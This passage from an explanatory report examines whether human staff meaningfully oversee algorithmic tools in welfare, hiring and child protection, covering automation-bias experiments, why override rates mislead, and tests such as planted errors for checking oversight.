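His larger complaint is that promising a human decision makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should trust. Austria's employment service praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Detroit's police chief blamed detectives for a wrongful arrest that followed a facial recognition match, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

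Green wants agencies to justify a tool publicly, with evidence that their staff can oversee it, before they use it in high-stakes decisions. Agencies would test the tool on lay people in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body, such as a city council, would approve or reject the plan. Green says managers who trust a tool only because they expect staff to override it often should improve it, or stop using it if they can't.

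Staff catch errors in some settings, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found in Allegheny and Green acknowledges. The later Colorado trial suggests that a tool can help a team without replacing its judgement. Improving the tool isn't always possible. Giving Priya's tool more data would not have revealed that Nadia had nowhere to sleep, because Nadia first mentioned it in the meeting. Green's answer is to leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people unless tests show that the tool helps them.

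Cost is a more serious objection, because a small council can't run two rounds of experiments for every product. But in the Swedish results, caseworkers' departures from the tool did slightly more harm than good, which is a reason not to assume that oversight works. The burden of proof seems right where a mistake could take away someone's income or leave a child in danger, though a much cheaper test is enough for a tool that suggests optional courses.

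### What people do with bad advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants may still have given the algorithm's prediction some weight.

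The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Overrides can therefore add discrimination even if the tool errs equally often for all clients, because staff correct its errors for some clients but not others.

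A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, in which case that alertness may fade.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's research service. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair version reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Reporting on the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This supports Green's advice to fix the tool, although the remaining nationality bias shows that fixing it has limits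 too.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. Participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without biased advice, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time with it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed task meant to reveal unconscious associations, bias fell by 13%, which would still leave most of it in place.

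Better software may make people check less. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites earlier evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". In that earlier research, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI.

These participants made simulated choices about people they would never meet, whereas a social worker may have heard the call and will have to answer for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to account for a decision to others reduced automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks tended to increase reliance on the tool. A busy job centre can easily have time pressure, complex cases and little accountability, so it can't assume that its staff will do better than the experiments suggest and has to test them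 in their own working conditions.

### Why an override rate proves little

Managers often first check how often staff override the tool, because the software can count overrides. Suppose two teams each handle 1,000 cases. The tool makes 100 wrong recommendations to each team, and each team overrides 50 recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
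| Errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Errors added | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 70 | 140 |

Both teams override 5% of the tool's recommendations. Team A has removed almost a third of the errors, while Team B would have done better to accept every recommendation.

If W is the number of wrong recommendations, c the errors corrected and a the errors added, then

wrong decisions = W − c + a

The override rate includes both right and wrong overrides, so it does not show whether a team improves on the tool. If all errors do equal harm, a team does so only when more than half of its overrides are right.

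Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Suppose a child protection team overrides 50 recommendations to dismiss a report. Ten of the reports involve a child in danger, and the other 40 lead to unnecessary visits. Four in five of the overrides were wrong, but if missing a child in danger is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the team has prevented 100 units of harm and caused 40.

A minimum override rate would be a bad target. A team could meet it by overriding the tool at random, while careful staff with a very accurate tool might fail. Counting overrides can also miss disagreement. In Poland, some caseworkers changed the answers entered into the tool instead of overriding the profile it produced.

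### Overrides vary with vacancies and the calendar

The same staff may override more in some weeks than in others. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines records from homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgement rather than a scoring tool. They placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and more stable. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household, and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

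Caseworkers sometimes chose a shelter when the decision tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of this were 19% lower after a week in which about four more households than usual left transitional housing, and 16% higher after a week in which about six more than usual left shelters. Staff seem to have judged similar households differently depending on where there was room.

The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays, and 24% lower at weekends, than from Tuesday to Friday. They were 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year starts. Pokharel and colleagues treat these calendar results as descriptive, because the cases may also differ by day and month. For example, a household that has waited all weekend may be in worse shape by Monday.

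They also offer a model of why a caseworker might follow a recommendation she disagrees with. Suppose she can override only once in the next two days, because there is one spare place. Let p be the chance that tomorrow's recommendation will already be the best choice, and g the average gain from overriding it if it isn't. The value of saving her override is

(1 − p) × g

If p is 0.5 and g is 10 points of benefit, she should wait unless overriding today would gain at least 5 points. She would let a 3-point mistake stand even though she had noticed it. With more places, she could correct both.

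In the model, how often a caseworker overrides depends on how the gains vary between cases, and multiplying them all by ten would not change it. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, she should save them for the disasters, but if the gains are all similar, she should use them sooner. Two equally good offices could therefore have different override rates. The St Louis data fit the idea that scarcity affects discretion, but they can't show that caseworkers reason this way. Before comparing teams, a service should at least record how many places were free each day.

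### Six tests and what they can show

The ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A service could check its own practice with six tests, none of which would be enough alone.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong recommendations | How often staff catch a known kind of error | Whether they would catch one that nobody thought to plant |
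| A judgement before the output appears | How often the tool changes someone's mind, and in which direction | Whether the change was right, unless testers know the answer |
| Blind second review | Whether another practitioner decides the same way without the tool | Which of them is right |
| Time per case | Whether staff had time to check | Whether they used it |
| Results by client group | Whether staff catch fewer errors for some people | Why, or whether a small difference is real |
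| Interviews about pressure to agree | What happens to staff who disagree | How common the pressure is, or influence that staff haven't noticed |

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether a decision was biased without knowing the right outcome. In a real case, that outcome may take a year to emerge, or may never emerge. Planting an error in a file solves this problem, because a tester who has removed two years of caring from the file knows what the caseworker should find.

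The service first has to decide which errors matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example that sets out the goal of the task, the risks and the outcomes before describing the software. In that example, the risk is that the tool rates applicants below their actual suitability. Daniel's service might start its list of errors with carers who score too low and records that are out of date. The list should also include unfair recommendations, because oversight under the AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Testers could check for these by giving two groups of staff the same file, with only the name and nationality changed between groups.

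If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the service can't tell whether they usually catch such errors or usually miss them. If they caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50–70%. Fifty caseworkers could test 100 planted errors by reviewing ten files each, two of which contain an error. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 83 hours in total. Results from the same caseworker tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat greater than these intervals show.

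The other eight files are just as important, because someone who overrides every recommendation will catch every error. Suppose staff catch 60% of the wrong recommendations but also reject 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 real cases with 100 wrong recommendations, they would leave 40 errors and add 90, for a total of 130, compared with 100 if they had always followed the tool. At the same catch rate, they would improve on the tool only if they rejected fewer than about 7% of the right recommendations.

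Staff may also score low because the screen hid information they needed, not because they were careless. Testers should check in advance that a caseworker could find each error with the information and time she normally has.

### How to plant errors without harming anyone

The safest method is to use closed cases. Testers remove the names, change one fact or recommendation, and load the files into a training copy of the system. No client can lose anything, but staff know they are being tested and will probably be more careful than usual, so their score is closer to their best work than to their work on a busy day.

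For a more realistic test, the service can book invented clients into ordinary appointments. An actor playing Daniel, for example, would mention his mother only if the caseworker asked about the gap. This uses up appointments, so a service with a long queue should do it sparingly. Somebody must also stop any resulting letter, payment or referral from leaving the system.

Testers should not show false recommendations in real cases about child protection, benefits or urgent need. A colleague assigned to correct the decision could be off sick, or the client could hear the wrong answer first. Testers should also delete invented test cases from the records that analysts use to retrain the model.

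Staff should know that tests will happen, though not when, and managers should agree the rules with the staff union. The service should use the results to judge the tool, screen and workload together, not to discipline individuals. Caseworkers who fear punishment for missing an error may override the tool far too often while they think a test is running.

### Reading the other results

Asking staff for their judgement before they see the tool's output can improve their decisions as well as measure them. Green cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm after first making a preliminary decision. The test therefore changes the behaviour it measures, and a service that uses it for only a week may not learn how staff decide the rest of the time.

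The blind reviewer should see the same information as the first practitioner, but not the tool's output or the practitioner's decision. The sample must include people whom the tool recommended for less help, because staff may check those cases least, as the ICO found in recruitment. High agreement can be misleading, because two caseworkers who each put 90% of people in standard support at random would agree in about 82% of cases.

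Small samples make it hard to compare groups. If staff caught 8 of 10 errors about natives and 4 of 10 about immigrants, chance alone could easily produce the gap. The service should plant more errors before it draws a conclusion, and meanwhile ask a reviewer to read the six files in which staff missed an error about an immigrant.

Someone outside the management line should interview staff. The interviewer should ask "When did you last disagree, and what happened next?", which is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Do you feel free to disagree?", to which most staff will say yes. The interviewer should also ask about targets, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overriding should not harm a worker's career where managers measure how many cases staff complete.

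One round of testing won't be enough. The same work cites a study of Kentucky judges who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A service could test before launch, after six months and whenever the supplier updates the model, even if the update makes it more accurate.

None of the six tests shows whether clients are better off with the tool. To find that out, the service needs to compare staff who use the tool with staff who work without it, as in Colorado.

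### What should follow a failed test

The service should set the pass mark before it sees the results, or managers will be tempted to lower it. If the mark is half of all planted errors, a score of 12 out of 20 is above it, but the confidence interval includes detection rates well below half. Where a wrong decision could make someone lose their home or income, the service should treat that score as a fail until a larger test gives a clear result.

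| What the tests find | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had the information, time and freedom to catch the errors, but missed them | Retrain them with known wrong cases and test again | The operations manager |
| Staff couldn't see the error, had no time to look or feared the consequences of disagreeing | Change the screen, the workload or the targets | The senior manager who controls the budget and the supplier's contract |
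| Staff do badly with one client group or type of decision | Stop using the tool for those cases | The safety officer |
| Staff decide worse with the tool than without it, or still fail after retraining and redesign | Withdraw the tool | The safety officer at once, with the board to confirm |

Managers will usually prefer retraining because it is cheap and leaves the tool in place. Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. A service should therefore allow only one round of retraining, with a date set for the next test, before it redesigns or withdraws the tool. It should also withdraw any tool whose use is unlawful, however well staff do in the tests.

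When the tool performs well but staff oversee it badly, a manager might propose letting the software decide alone. For a minor decision that follows a fixed rule, this could be better than paying staff to approve recommendations without judging them. The service would have to tell people that software makes the decision and provide the legal safeguards for such decisions. Where the law requires an official to use discretion, the service would have to fix the oversight or do without the tool.

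The safety officer's power to stop the tool matters here because the manager who bought it may see withdrawing it as an admission that she wasted the money. Only the board or a committee of elected councillors should be able to restart the tool after a failed test, and only after publishing the results.

Suspending a tool is practical only if staff can still work without it. Green notes that automation can weaken people's skills, so a service could switch the tool off for one day a month. This would keep staff in practice and give the service some cases decided without the tool for comparison.

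The service should also review past decisions that may contain the errors staff missed in the tests, without waiting for people like Daniel to complain. It should start with the people who got less support.
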